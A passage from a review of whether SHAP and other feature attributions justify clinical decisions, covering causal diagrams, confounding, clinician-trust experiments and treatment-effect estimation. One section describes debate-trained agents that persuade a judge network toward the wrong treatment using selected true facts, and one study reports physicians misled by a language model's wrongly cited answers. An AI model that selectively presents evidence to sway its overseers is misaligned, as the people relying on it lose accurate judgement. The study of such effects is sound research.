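Some researchers openly interpret Shapley values as causal effects and explain what would justify this. Schwartz, Steele and colleagues (2022), in *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, analysed 9,504 sets of gait measurements from a referral centre. A patient with cerebral palsy may have weak muscles, stiff joints and twisted bones at once, and doctors need to know which is making it hard to walk. Schwartz and colleagues therefore drew a causal diagram with 10 groups of variables and 23 arrows, based on what they knew about walking.

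For each cause, epidemiologists use a causal diagram to find an adjustment set, the other variables a model must include to isolate that cause's effect. Different causes need different sets because a variable can be a confounder for one effect and a mediator for another, so a single model containing every feature can't be trusted to give all the effects correctly. Reading all the effects from one model is a common mistake that epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table in which papers often print such results. Most clinical SHAP plots come from a model of this kind.

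The causal claim depends on the diagram, and data can refute only part of the diagram. A diagram implies that certain variables should be unrelated once others are held fixed, which researchers can check. Schwartz and colleagues point out that passing these checks is necessary but doesn't prove the diagram correct. A weak point is the patient's underlying medical condition, which affects nearly everything else and which they can't fully measure. They use the diagnosis instead and accept that it captures only some of the relevant differences between patients.

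Even if the diagram is right, a Shapley value may not be the number a surgeon needs. Suppose each degree of inward twist in the thigh bone makes the foot turn in by half a degree. Patients average 30 degrees of twist, and one patient has 50. Her Shapley value for twist is 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 10 degrees of in-turning. But an operation that reduced the twist to 20 degrees would reduce the in-turning by 0.5 × (50 − 20) = 15 degrees. The surgeon needs the effect per degree and the planned change in twist, not a comparison with the average patient. Schwartz and colleagues describe the model only as plausible and say that its new hypotheses need testing by simulation or experiment.

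In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (*Nature*, 2021), Liu, Rizzo and colleagues treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that a trial's entry rule had no effect. They asked whether lung cancer trials exclude too many patients. Using the records of 61,094 patients, they imitated completed trials and applied different combinations of the trials' entry rules. For each combination they estimated the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate on the new treatment with the rate on the alternative, so a figure below 1 favours the new treatment. The features were the entry rules, and each rule's Shapley value was its average contribution to the hazard ratio. They found that many common rules, including several based on laboratory tests, made little difference.

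This comes closer to answering a causal question than a typical SHAP plot does, because the output is itself an estimated treatment effect. However, a Shapley value near zero can hide effects that cancel out, as in the earlier example of a drug and high lactate.

| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Only the first | 0.76 |
| Only the second | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The first rule lowers the hazard ratio by 0.04 if added before the second and raises it by 0.04 if added after it, so its Shapley value is zero. The second rule's value is zero for the same reason. Yet dropping either rule from a trial that uses both would lower the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.76.

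Liu and colleagues have better evidence than the Shapley values alone. They reran the imitation trials with looser rules, and on average the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. This tests the proposed change directly, though the result still depends on how well they adjusted for differences between treated and untreated patients. It also doesn't settle whether a trial should drop a rule, since some rules exist to protect patients from side effects that may not show up in survival.

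### Disclaimers and practical advice

Other papers say that their attributions aren't causal but still base advice on them. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted whether fertility treatment would lead to a live birth, using data from 7,773 egg collections at a hospital in Guangxi, China. They warn that a high SHAP value for age or embryo quality doesn't mean that changing either would alter the chance of a birth. They then suggest that doctors use the attributions to counsel individual patients, and that clinics prioritize collecting the model's eight features.

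The advice about data collection doesn't need a causal claim and has direct evidence to support it. The model reached an AUC of 0.762 with eight features and 0.761 with twelve, so the extra four added nothing useful to the predictions.

Using attributions to counsel patients is riskier. A doctor can reasonably tell a 43-year-old that her age counts heavily against her in the model. But clinics choose some of the model's other features, including the treatment protocol, the number of embryos transferred, and whether the embryo is fresh or frozen, which was the third most influential feature. The paper's disclaimer is correct, but a patient probably won't have read it. If she sees "fresh transfer" counting against her, she might ask for a frozen one, even though the SHAP value can't distinguish the effect of freezing from doctors' reasons for choosing it.

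She could also misunderstand what a feature records. "Embryo quality" in this study combines the number of embryos transferred with the number of good ones.

| Level | Embryos transferred | High-quality embryos | Average SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | +0.42 |

These values are on the model's internal scale, not in percentage points. Fu and colleagues explain the coding in their methods and warn that it isn't a grade for each embryo, but in their discussion they describe the levels as improvements in grade, each adding measurably to the chance of a birth. Moving from level 3 to level 4 means transferring a second, poorer embryo as well. The table doesn't show the effect of that either, because the number of embryos is a separate feature with its own attribution.

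Some features become known too late to justify the decision a patient faces. Embryo quality is unknown until after the clinic collects the eggs, so it can't be a reason for or against starting treatment. The model had an AUC of 0.693 when it used only information available beforehand.

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more restrained in *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*. They studied patients with septic shock, a severe infection that causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Their model uses the first six hours of vasopressor treatment to predict whether a patient will stabilize over the next 18 hours. They developed it on 3,445 patients from a Boston hospital and tested it on 453 from 47 other American hospitals. In the SHAP results, a higher vasopressor dose generally lowered the predicted chance of stabilizing. Lu and colleagues say that the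 model shouldn't be a direct basis for choosing a vasopressor or adjusting its dose, so this result shouldn't be read as advice to give less of the drug. They think the model could at most prompt doctors to reassess a patient.

They also retrained the model without the maximum and average vasopressor doses, a test that few readers of a SHAP plot could do themselves. SHAP had ranked the maximum dose among the ten most influential features, but the AUC only changed from 0.720 to 0.722 in Boston and from 0.730 to 0.739 in the other hospitals. The model could therefore predict just as well without a highly ranked feature, presumably because other features carried the same information.

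The attribution to the top feature, average blood pressure, has a different problem. It is correct, but it gives a doctor who is already watching the blood pressure monitor little reason to do anything new. Patients counted as stable only if their blood pressure stayed high enough without any increase in vasopressor treatment, so the attribution largely reflects that patients with better blood pressure early on tended to have it later. In the 47 other hospitals, average blood pressure alone had an AUC of 0.735, about the same as the full model.

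The definition of "stable" also matters. Lu and colleagues found 607 patients in the Boston data who had successfully come off vasopressors but were classed as not stabilized under the original definition. Reclassifying them raised the proportion of stable patients from 42% to 59%. So a feature that counted against stabilization in the original model was partly a feature of patients who were recovering well.

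These papers can't show how often clinical researchers give causal advice based only on attributions. Measuring that would require a systematic count of such wording in a large sample of SHAP papers, and none of them includes one.

### Plausibility as a test

Researchers are often reassured when a model's top features match medical knowledge. Fu and colleagues write that their model centres on established determinants of live birth, which they say supports the biological plausibility of its predictions. Lu and colleagues found similar agreement in septic shock but say that it doesn't validate any causal effect or biological mechanism. The guide *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* proposes a formal test of plausibility, which a model fails if its main explanations depend mostly on features without a plausible mechanism. But it also warns that confounding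 or data errors can make features rank highly in SHAP.

The guide's own example shows how much the test depends on interpretation. A model that predicts infection with the bacterium *E. coli* among 52,554 intensive-care patients relied most on sex, age, sepsis, sedatives and potassium. *E. coli* infection can cause sepsis, so sepsis may be a result of the infection even though it looks like a plausible predictor. Sedated patients often have breathing tubes and urinary catheters, which can let bacteria in. A reviewer could pass the model because of this indirect link, or fail it because the sedatives themselves don't cause the infection.

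The way researchers choose features makes agreement even less informative. Lu and colleagues selected their 27 candidates partly for clinical relevance and earlier evidence, which is good practice, so whichever feature ranked highest would have looked sensible. Only the direction of a feature's influence could really have been surprising.

An attribution can mislead even when its direction is right. Suppose 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die. Those who also have either of two other conditions would have a 25% risk on an ordinary ward, but hospitals send them all to intensive care, which lowers the risk to 8% for the first condition and 15% for the second. A model trained on the records will treat the first condition as protective, and a doctor will probably notice the error. The asthma error was easy to catch because intensive care had more than cancelled out the extra danger. The model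 will treat the second condition as raising the risk by 5 points, which looks right, but anyone who used it to decide who could safely stay on an ordinary ward would underestimate that group's risk by 10 points.

A plausible list of features is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to act on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all models are safe for a certain decision, and that the top features look sensible in 90% of the safe models and 70% of the unsafe ones. A model with sensible-looking features then has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56% chance of being safe, only slightly above the initial 50%. A model with odd-looking features has a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25% chance, so an odd feature is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is unsafe.

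Surprising features can also reflect real patterns. The asthma rule predicted outcomes accurately for patients who received the usual care. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (Komatsu, 2026) gives examples of doctors recognizing new diseases from a few unexpected cases, including takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a sudden weakening of the heart muscle that can resemble a heart attack. Researchers who discarded every model with an unfamiliar feature would also discard any discoveries. Komatsu recommends treating SHAP results as hypotheses and testing them on separate data.

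Researchers should first check that the result isn't an accident of the method. Komatsu notes that two kinds of model trained on the same data can rank features differently. The ranking can also change with the measure of importance. In the fertility study, SHAP put the woman's age first, while the measure Fu and colleagues used to select features put embryo quality first and age third. The guide suggests recalculating SHAP values on 1,000 random resamples of the patients and rejecting models whose top features keep changing.

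Such checks can expose results that depend on chance, but they don't expose confounding. Asthma lowered the predicted risk in both the 1990s rules and the 2015 model, and it would have done so in almost any resample of the same patients. Records from a second group of hospitals would have shown the same pattern if those hospitals also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. To find out what the pattern meant, someone had to ask how the hospitals treated patients with asthma.

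## Experiments on how clinicians and others use attributions

The researchers who noticed the asthma rule were studying the model, whereas a doctor on a ward is looking after a patient and may spend only a few seconds on the list of features beside a prediction. Different experiments measure different outcomes to test whether the list helps. Trust is how far people say they believe a model, and agreement is how often they follow it. Correct decisions are those that match the right answer, whether or not the model gave it.

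Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice and is right about 80 patients in 100. A doctor who accepts 70% of both the right and the wrong advice accepts 56 correct answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, so she decides correctly for 62 patients. If an explanation persuades her to accept 85% of both, she decides correctly for 71 (68 + 3). Her decisions improve although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model were right only half the time, she would decide correctly for 50 patients with or without the explanation. Researchers therefore have to count doctors' responses to correct and wrong advice separately.

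### Biased models and heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians with an ordinary model and deliberately biased ones. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without a model, three with the ordinary model's predictions, and three with a biased model's. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

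The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well as predictions. The explanations were heatmaps, which are attributions whose features are parts of an image, with colours marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3 to 77.8).

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
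|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The interval also includes a gain of 7 points, which would undo more than half of the harm from the biased models, so the trial doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless. Still, clinicians who saw the biased models' heatmaps did much worse than clinicians with no model.

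The heatmaps contained a reason to reject the bad predictions. On one X-ray, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. To catch the error, they would have had to infer from the highlighted bones that the model was estimating age and using it to predict pneumonia. A list that named age and gave it a large score might have been easier to challenge, but the trial didn't test one.

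### Named features and an insulin dose

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions with named features on a treatment decision. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a method related to SHAP divides each recommendation among single features and pairs of features. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases on three occasions at least a week apart, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Three specialists set the reference doses.

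| What clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's records only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation to the dose reduced the error from 1.01 to 0.89 units, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Some of the reduction may also reflect practice, since everyone saw the same cases and went through the conditions in the same order. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from clinicians with one to three years' experience, but confidence rose among both junior and senior clinicians.

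In ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanation with a false one, without telling the clinicians, by shuffling which contribution went with which feature. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were affected most. This is evidence that clinicians respond to an explanation's content, not merely its presence, and that a bad explanation can lead them to use good advice less well. However, the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the doses became.

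The genuine explanations may misrepresent the model. After a panel of specialists reviewed early versions, the engineers constrained the attribution calculation so that its results agreed with medical knowledge, but the constraints did not apply to the model that recommends the dose. For example, one patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. The original attribution counted this combination as a reason for less insulin, while the constrained version counted it as a reason for more, which makes more medical sense. If the model did treat the combination as a reason for less insulin, the constrained attribution hid a fault that the original had revealed.

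Specialists judged 52.5% of the items in the original explanations fully correct, compared with 74.3% in the final version. They judged the items against medical knowledge, so the increase can't show that the final version still describes the model. A doctor who relied on the final version might be reading the kind of rationalization that Babic and colleagues describe.

### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

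Other studies also find that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was too small to distinguish from chance.

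Two recent experiments measured acceptance of correct and wrong advice separately, though the explanations were written in ordinary language and were not attributions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. Overall performance improved, but participants may simply have accepted more advice of both kinds, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell the two apart.

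The pattern is clearer in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), where 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. Some of the model's answers included a supporting citation.

| Situation | Without a citation | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
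| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were far more likely to give up a correct answer when the model's wrong answer included a citation. Citations may therefore mislead people, even though they refer to evidence outside the model and so look more like justifications than attributions do. The wrong answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

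*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the wider literature, describes a more encouraging study that varied whether advice to clinicians was correct. Explanations improved overall performance, which combined agreement with correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice. But such a score can rise through agreement alone, and the review also lists this study among three in which clinicians' reliance was associated with over-reliance or a related bias.

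*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Ellenrieder and colleagues that gives stronger evidence in favour of attributions. Radiologists who worked with a poorly performing model learned false lessons from it, and heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients reduced this effect. Radiologists also learned more from a good model with heatmaps than from a good model without them. So attributions can sometimes protect people from a bad model, at least when the outcome measured is what they learn.

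Who benefits is unclear. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reports an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 223 doctors. Annotations on X-rays helped emergency and internal medicine doctors diagnose more accurately, but radiologists showed no significant gain. The annotations didn't noticeably change either group's confidence, so accuracy can improve without any increase in trust. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) discusses work by Xu and colleagues, who found that experienced physicians resisted wrong advice on skin conditions better than lay people did.

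By contrast, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found that clinicians with more years of practice followed the system more. Its ten participants followed the system 86% of the time on average, even though some of its predictions were wrong. Ten people are too few to settle whether experience increases reliance, and the cases the model got wrong also seemed to be the hardest, on which anyone might have wanted help.

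### What clinicians prefer

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres to compare types of explanation. Their neural network estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The participants saw five synthetic cases, all at high risk, and three explanations of each:

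- an attribution, made with Integrated Gradients
- a counterfactual, which shows changes to the patient's data that would bring the predicted risk below a cut-off
- a rule, which lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction above the cut-off

Before seeing any explanation, participants listed the five features they thought best indicated the patient's high risk. They could revise the list after each explanation. They also rated their agreement with statements, such as that the explanation had increased their trust, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

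| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of changes to the list of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize them. Their lead was modest, though, and in a final questionnaire about each type of explanation in general, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Attributions may also have had an advantage because their display included any features that appeared in the other two explanations of the same case.

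These ratings are good evidence of which display clinicians would like. They don't show that an attribution justifies a prediction, because the participants had no opportunity to be right or wrong. Every case was high-risk, nobody chose a treatment, and no patient had an outcome. The changes to the lists show that attributions influenced what clinicians thought was important, but a misleading attribution could have had the same effect.

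In the study's own example, the attribution gives a large positive share to the amount of oxygen the patient was getting. According to the counterfactual, the predicted risk would fall below the cut-off if the patient had a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen. Both may describe the model accurately, but a doctor who turned down the oxygen to reduce the risk could kill the patient. Participants rated how well they understood the explanations, but the study didn't test whether they would have taken this one as advice.

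People may also like an explanation because it agrees with what they already believe. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". But an explanation that always matched her own view would never alert her to a mistake, whether the model's or her own.

Preferences also vary between studies. In an experiment described in the imaging review, 118 people without medical expertise found counterfactual images more understandable, trustworthy and satisfying than LIME or another attribution method. In a diabetes study that Gambetti and colleagues cover, practitioners found SHAP too complex and preferred bar charts comparing the patient with others. Preferring an explanation therefore doesn't show that it justifies a prediction, because preferences can depend on whom the researchers recruited.

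Of Brown's 39 participants, 30 wanted to see only the few most important features. A short list is easier to read, but its numbers no longer add up to the prediction, and it may omit a feature that a doctor would have questioned.

### How strong the evidence is

Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations of clinical systems. More than 80% used methods that explain a model after training, such as SHAP and heatmaps, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. They classified clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. However, clinicians can view explanations favorably without performing better. In one neurology study, clinicians who found the explanations clearer performed worse. In a cardiology study, LIME increased doctors' confidence without changing their decisions.

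An increase in agreement can be just as hard to interpret. When 63 clinicians considered how much blood to order for chest surgery, adding a written clinical explanation to the SHAP chart increased their trust and satisfaction, and their acceptance of the model's recommendation. Greater acceptance helps patients if the recommendation is right, but if it is wrong, clinicians waste blood or order too little.

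Findings on trust alone are mixed. Rosenbacke screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no significant effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. In one of the mixed studies, of 41 practitioners and chemotherapy prescriptions, explanations made participants more inclined to accept recommendations but didn't help them spot the incorrect ones. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and the more recent imaging review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk.

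The designs of many studies couldn't have revealed a harmful effect. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges, so an explanation that made people accept all advice would have looked ideal. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heart rhythms increased their trust. The paper calls the survey strong validation of its approach but also says the survey isn't a clinical validation. Nobody tested whether the cardiologists trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

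### Placebo explanations

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) compared attributions with a placebo, as drug trials do because taking any pill can make people feel better. They showed 796 online participants bar charts of feature importance for pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and participants had to choose which would be more accurate in the real world. The right answer was always the New York model, because the test used New York listings.

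Some participants saw SHAP values, others saw the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, which are simple linear models, and the placebo group saw random numbers in the same chart format. The experiment used a basic version of the data and another with eight additional features, most of them yes-or-no.

| Explanation | Correct, basic features | Correct, additional features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
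| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random numbers contain no information, so 60.2% seems too high. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the instructions and chose whichever model had the smaller error on the example they were shown. That strategy gives the right answer in five of the ten basic comparisons and six of the other ten, close to the placebo group's scores.

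SHAP's benefit looks smaller when measured against a placebo than against chance. With the additional features, participants who saw SHAP did 19.5 points better than a coin toss but only 9.3 points better than the placebo group. With the basic features, their advantage over the placebo group was 3.1 points. Participants who saw the ridge weights with the additional features did 13.5 points worse than the placebo group, even though the weights described a simple model exactly. The participants were novices choosing between models, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to doctors judging predictions, but studies of doctors also need a placebo. The false explanations in the insulin study served a similar purpose.

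### SHAP features before a machine judge

In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) tested attributions explicitly as support for a decision, but with a program in place of the human reader. They used the records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each record had 44 features, and the possible treatments were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The program, a neural network that served as the judge, received six of a patient's features and scored how well they supported each of two treatments. They trained it by pairing the treatment the clinician had given with a randomly chosen alternative, and counting the clinician's treatment as the justified one.

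The judge favoured the clinician's treatment 65% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen features, and about 70% of the time when it saw the six that SHAP ranked highest for the decision. Sukovic and Radanovic also trained agents by debate. Two agents took turns revealing features, each in support of a different treatment, and the agent whose treatment the judge preferred won. The judge favoured the clinician's treatment almost 90% of the time when a debate-trained agent chose all six features to support it, and still about 85% of the time when an opponent chose three of the six.

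An agent that had trained without an opponent was much easier to refute. Once an adversary added three features of its own, the judge favoured the clinician's treatment only 38% of the time. Every feature in these contests was a real value from the patient's record, so a selection of true facts was enough to make the judge prefer the treatment that was wrong by the judge's own standard more often than not. This is a good argument for letting someone challenge the evidence behind a decision, since an attribution presents one selection of features and nobody rebuts it.

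The comparison with SHAP is uneven because the agents were trained to persuade this particular judge and SHAP was not. More importantly, the judge can't stand in for an ethical or medical authority. Its training labels reflect what local doctors usually do, and it sees six facts about the patient. If those doctors routinely gave too little fluid, the judge would learn to treat too little fluid as justified. Its judgments could have more authority if the labels came from specialists who had reviewed the full records, or from evidence about which treatment helps such patients. Even then, researchers would need to check that human judges respond to the evidence in the same way.

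### A direct test of justification

Researchers could test justification directly by keeping the prediction the same and varying the reasons for acting on it. Each pair of cases would have the same predicted risk, such as 28%, and the same recommended treatment. In one case, the input data are correct and a trial has found that the treatment helps similar patients. In the other, the lactate reading is high because the blood sample stood too long, or the treatment has never helped patients of this kind. Independent specialists would classify the cases in advance, using evidence beyond the attribution. Half the recommendations would be sound, so participants would not become more accurate just by accepting more of them.

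All the clinicians would have the full patient record. The researchers would randomly assign them to see one of the following:

- the prediction alone
- the prediction with its real attribution
- the prediction with an attribution taken from another patient, as a placebo
- the prediction with a written justification that states the expected benefit, the evidence for it, and why that benefit is a good enough reason to treat

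Each clinician would rate their trust, decide whether to follow the recommendation, and give a reason. These invented results show how the experiment could separate persuasion from better judgement:

| Result | Accept sound recommendations | Accept unsound recommendations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Attribution only persuades | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
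| Attribution improves judgement | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

Trust might be equally high in the last two rows. The stated reasons matter because a clinician can accept a sound recommendation for a bad reason. For example, she might think that a large share for lactate proves that lowering it will save the patient. The placebo group would show how much of any change came from simply seeing a chart.

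Such an experiment would have to be larger than most in this field. Suppose clinicians accept about 70% of recommendations, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in the difference in acceptance rates between sound and unsound cases. They would need roughly 660 decisions on each kind of case in each group. If every clinician judged 20 cases and the decisions were independent, that would take about 66 clinicians per group, or 264 across four groups.

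## Treatment-effect studies and trials: the evidence for a causal reason

In that experiment, specialists could call a recommendation sound only if someone had already found out whether the treatment helps such patients. That requires a study of the treatment itself, and some kinds of study depend on far more assumptions than others.

### Two different quantities

SHAP divides this quantity among the features:

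f(x) − baseline

A doctor choosing a treatment needs this one:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is a patient's outcome if she receives the treatment, and Y(0) is her outcome if she doesn't. E is the average, here over patients whose other characteristics, X, have the values x. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, use the contrast between Y(1) and Y(0) to distinguish explaining a prediction from explaining the effect of an intervention.

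For a severely ill patient on the drug in the simulated hospital, the first quantity is +19.9 percentage points and the second is −10.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe a real model with the same problem. The PREDICT model estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the primary care records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. This is probably because a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, leads doctors to prescribe the medication and also raises the risk of disease. A SHAP plot would correctly show that the medication entry raises her predicted risk, but if she stopped taking the medication for that reason, she could increase her real risk.

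### Conditions for estimating an effect from records

Researchers can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary hospital records. The treatment must be specific enough for different doctors to carry it out in much the same way, so "lower the lactate" does not qualify. The records must include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They must also include, for each kind of patient, some who received the treatment and some who did not.

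The simulated hospital meets these conditions because only severity influenced who got the drug. An analyst can therefore compare treated and untreated patients of equal severity, then average the differences over all the hospital's patients.

| Illness | Proportion of patients | Risk on the drug | Risk off the drug | Difference | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20% | 30% | 40% | −10 points | −2.0 points |
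| Mild | 80% | 4% | 5% | −1 point | −0.8 points |

The total is −2.8 points, the average reduction built into the simulation across all 1,000 patients. Estimating what would happen if the hospital withdrew the drug from the 260 patients now taking it requires the average for those patients. That average is larger, (180 × 10 + 80 × 1) / 260 = 7.2 points, because most of them are severely ill.

The estimate for severe patients is imprecise, though, because only 20 of them went without the drug. If 8 of those 20 died, the estimated risk without it is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 61%, so we can't rule out from these records that the drug harms severely ill patients. If the doctors had treated all 200, there would be no untreated severe patients to compare them with. Software would still output an untreated risk, but it would be extrapolating from mildly ill patients.

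Including more variables can also bias an estimate. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a study of covid-19 deaths in the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model included respiratory diseases, a mediator that probably hid much of the harm from smoking. The study's researchers had warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers initially concluded that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

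### Attributions of an estimated effect

Georgiades and Varnava's Causal Attribution Score (CAS) divides an estimated treatment effect, whereas the causal variants of Shapley values discussed earlier divide a prediction. The user names several treatments, the software estimates the average outcome under every combination of them, and Shapley's rule divides the effect of giving them all among the individual treatments.

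Suppose drug A alone lowers a patient's risk by 4 points, drug B alone lowers it by 2, and the two together lower it by 10. Drug A contributes 4 points if added first and 8 if added second, so its share is the average, 6 points. Drug B's share, calculated the same way, is 4 points. CAS reports these shares as 60% and 40% of the total.

If the estimates are right, these numbers describe effects on the patient, which no ordinary attribution does. But a doctor is most likely to ask what happens if the patient stops one of the drugs, and neither share shows that. If she is taking both and stops A, she loses 8 points of benefit, not 6. The percentages also omit the size and direction of the effects. Two drugs that lower the risk by 0.6 and 0.4 points would get these same scores, and so would a pair in which one lowers it by 6 points and the other raises it by 4. Georgiades and Varnava therefore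 tell users to keep the original effects, with their signs, when choosing what to do.

They tested CAS on eight simulated datasets of 2,200 people with three treatments. Its scores were off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.173 for a method that estimated each treatment's effect separately. The advantage disappeared when the treatments didn't interact. In all the simulations, who got which treatment depended only on variables available to the software, so the results don't show how CAS performs when a confounder is missing.

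They also used two economic datasets, but no clinical ones. One came from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. SHAP ranked having exactly one dependant 13th among the features that predicted how long people stayed unemployed. The same feature ranked second in a version of CAS that looks for characteristics associated with a larger or smaller effect of the bonus. This is good evidence that predicting an outcome and predicting who benefits are different tasks. However, the CAS ranking may not be reliable. For one typical person, the main analysis estimated the bonus's effect at −0.075 on a logarithmic scale, while five reruns averaged −0.155, with a standard deviation of 0.120.

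In *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, Huynh, Ngo and Tran (2026) applied Shapley's rule to an estimated effect in medicine. They studied 1,306 American adults with fatty liver disease but not diabetes. People have metabolic syndrome if they meet at least three of five criteria: a large waist, high triglycerides, low HDL cholesterol, high blood pressure and raised blood glucose. After adjusting for age, sex and other factors, they found that an elevated score on a test for liver scarring was 15.3 percentage points more common among those with the syndrome.

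To divide an effect among the five components, Huynh and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each of their 32 combinations.

| Component | Share (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raised glucose | +1.8 | −1.3 to +4.9 |
| Large waist | +0.6 | −2.5 to +3.7 |
| Low HDL cholesterol | −0.2 | −3.2 to +2.9 |
| High triglycerides | −0.6 | −4.2 to +3.1 |
| High blood pressure | −3.5 | −7.3 to +0.2 |

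Every interval includes zero. The shares add up to −1.8 points rather than 15.3 because they divide a different comparison, the one between people with all five components and everyone else.

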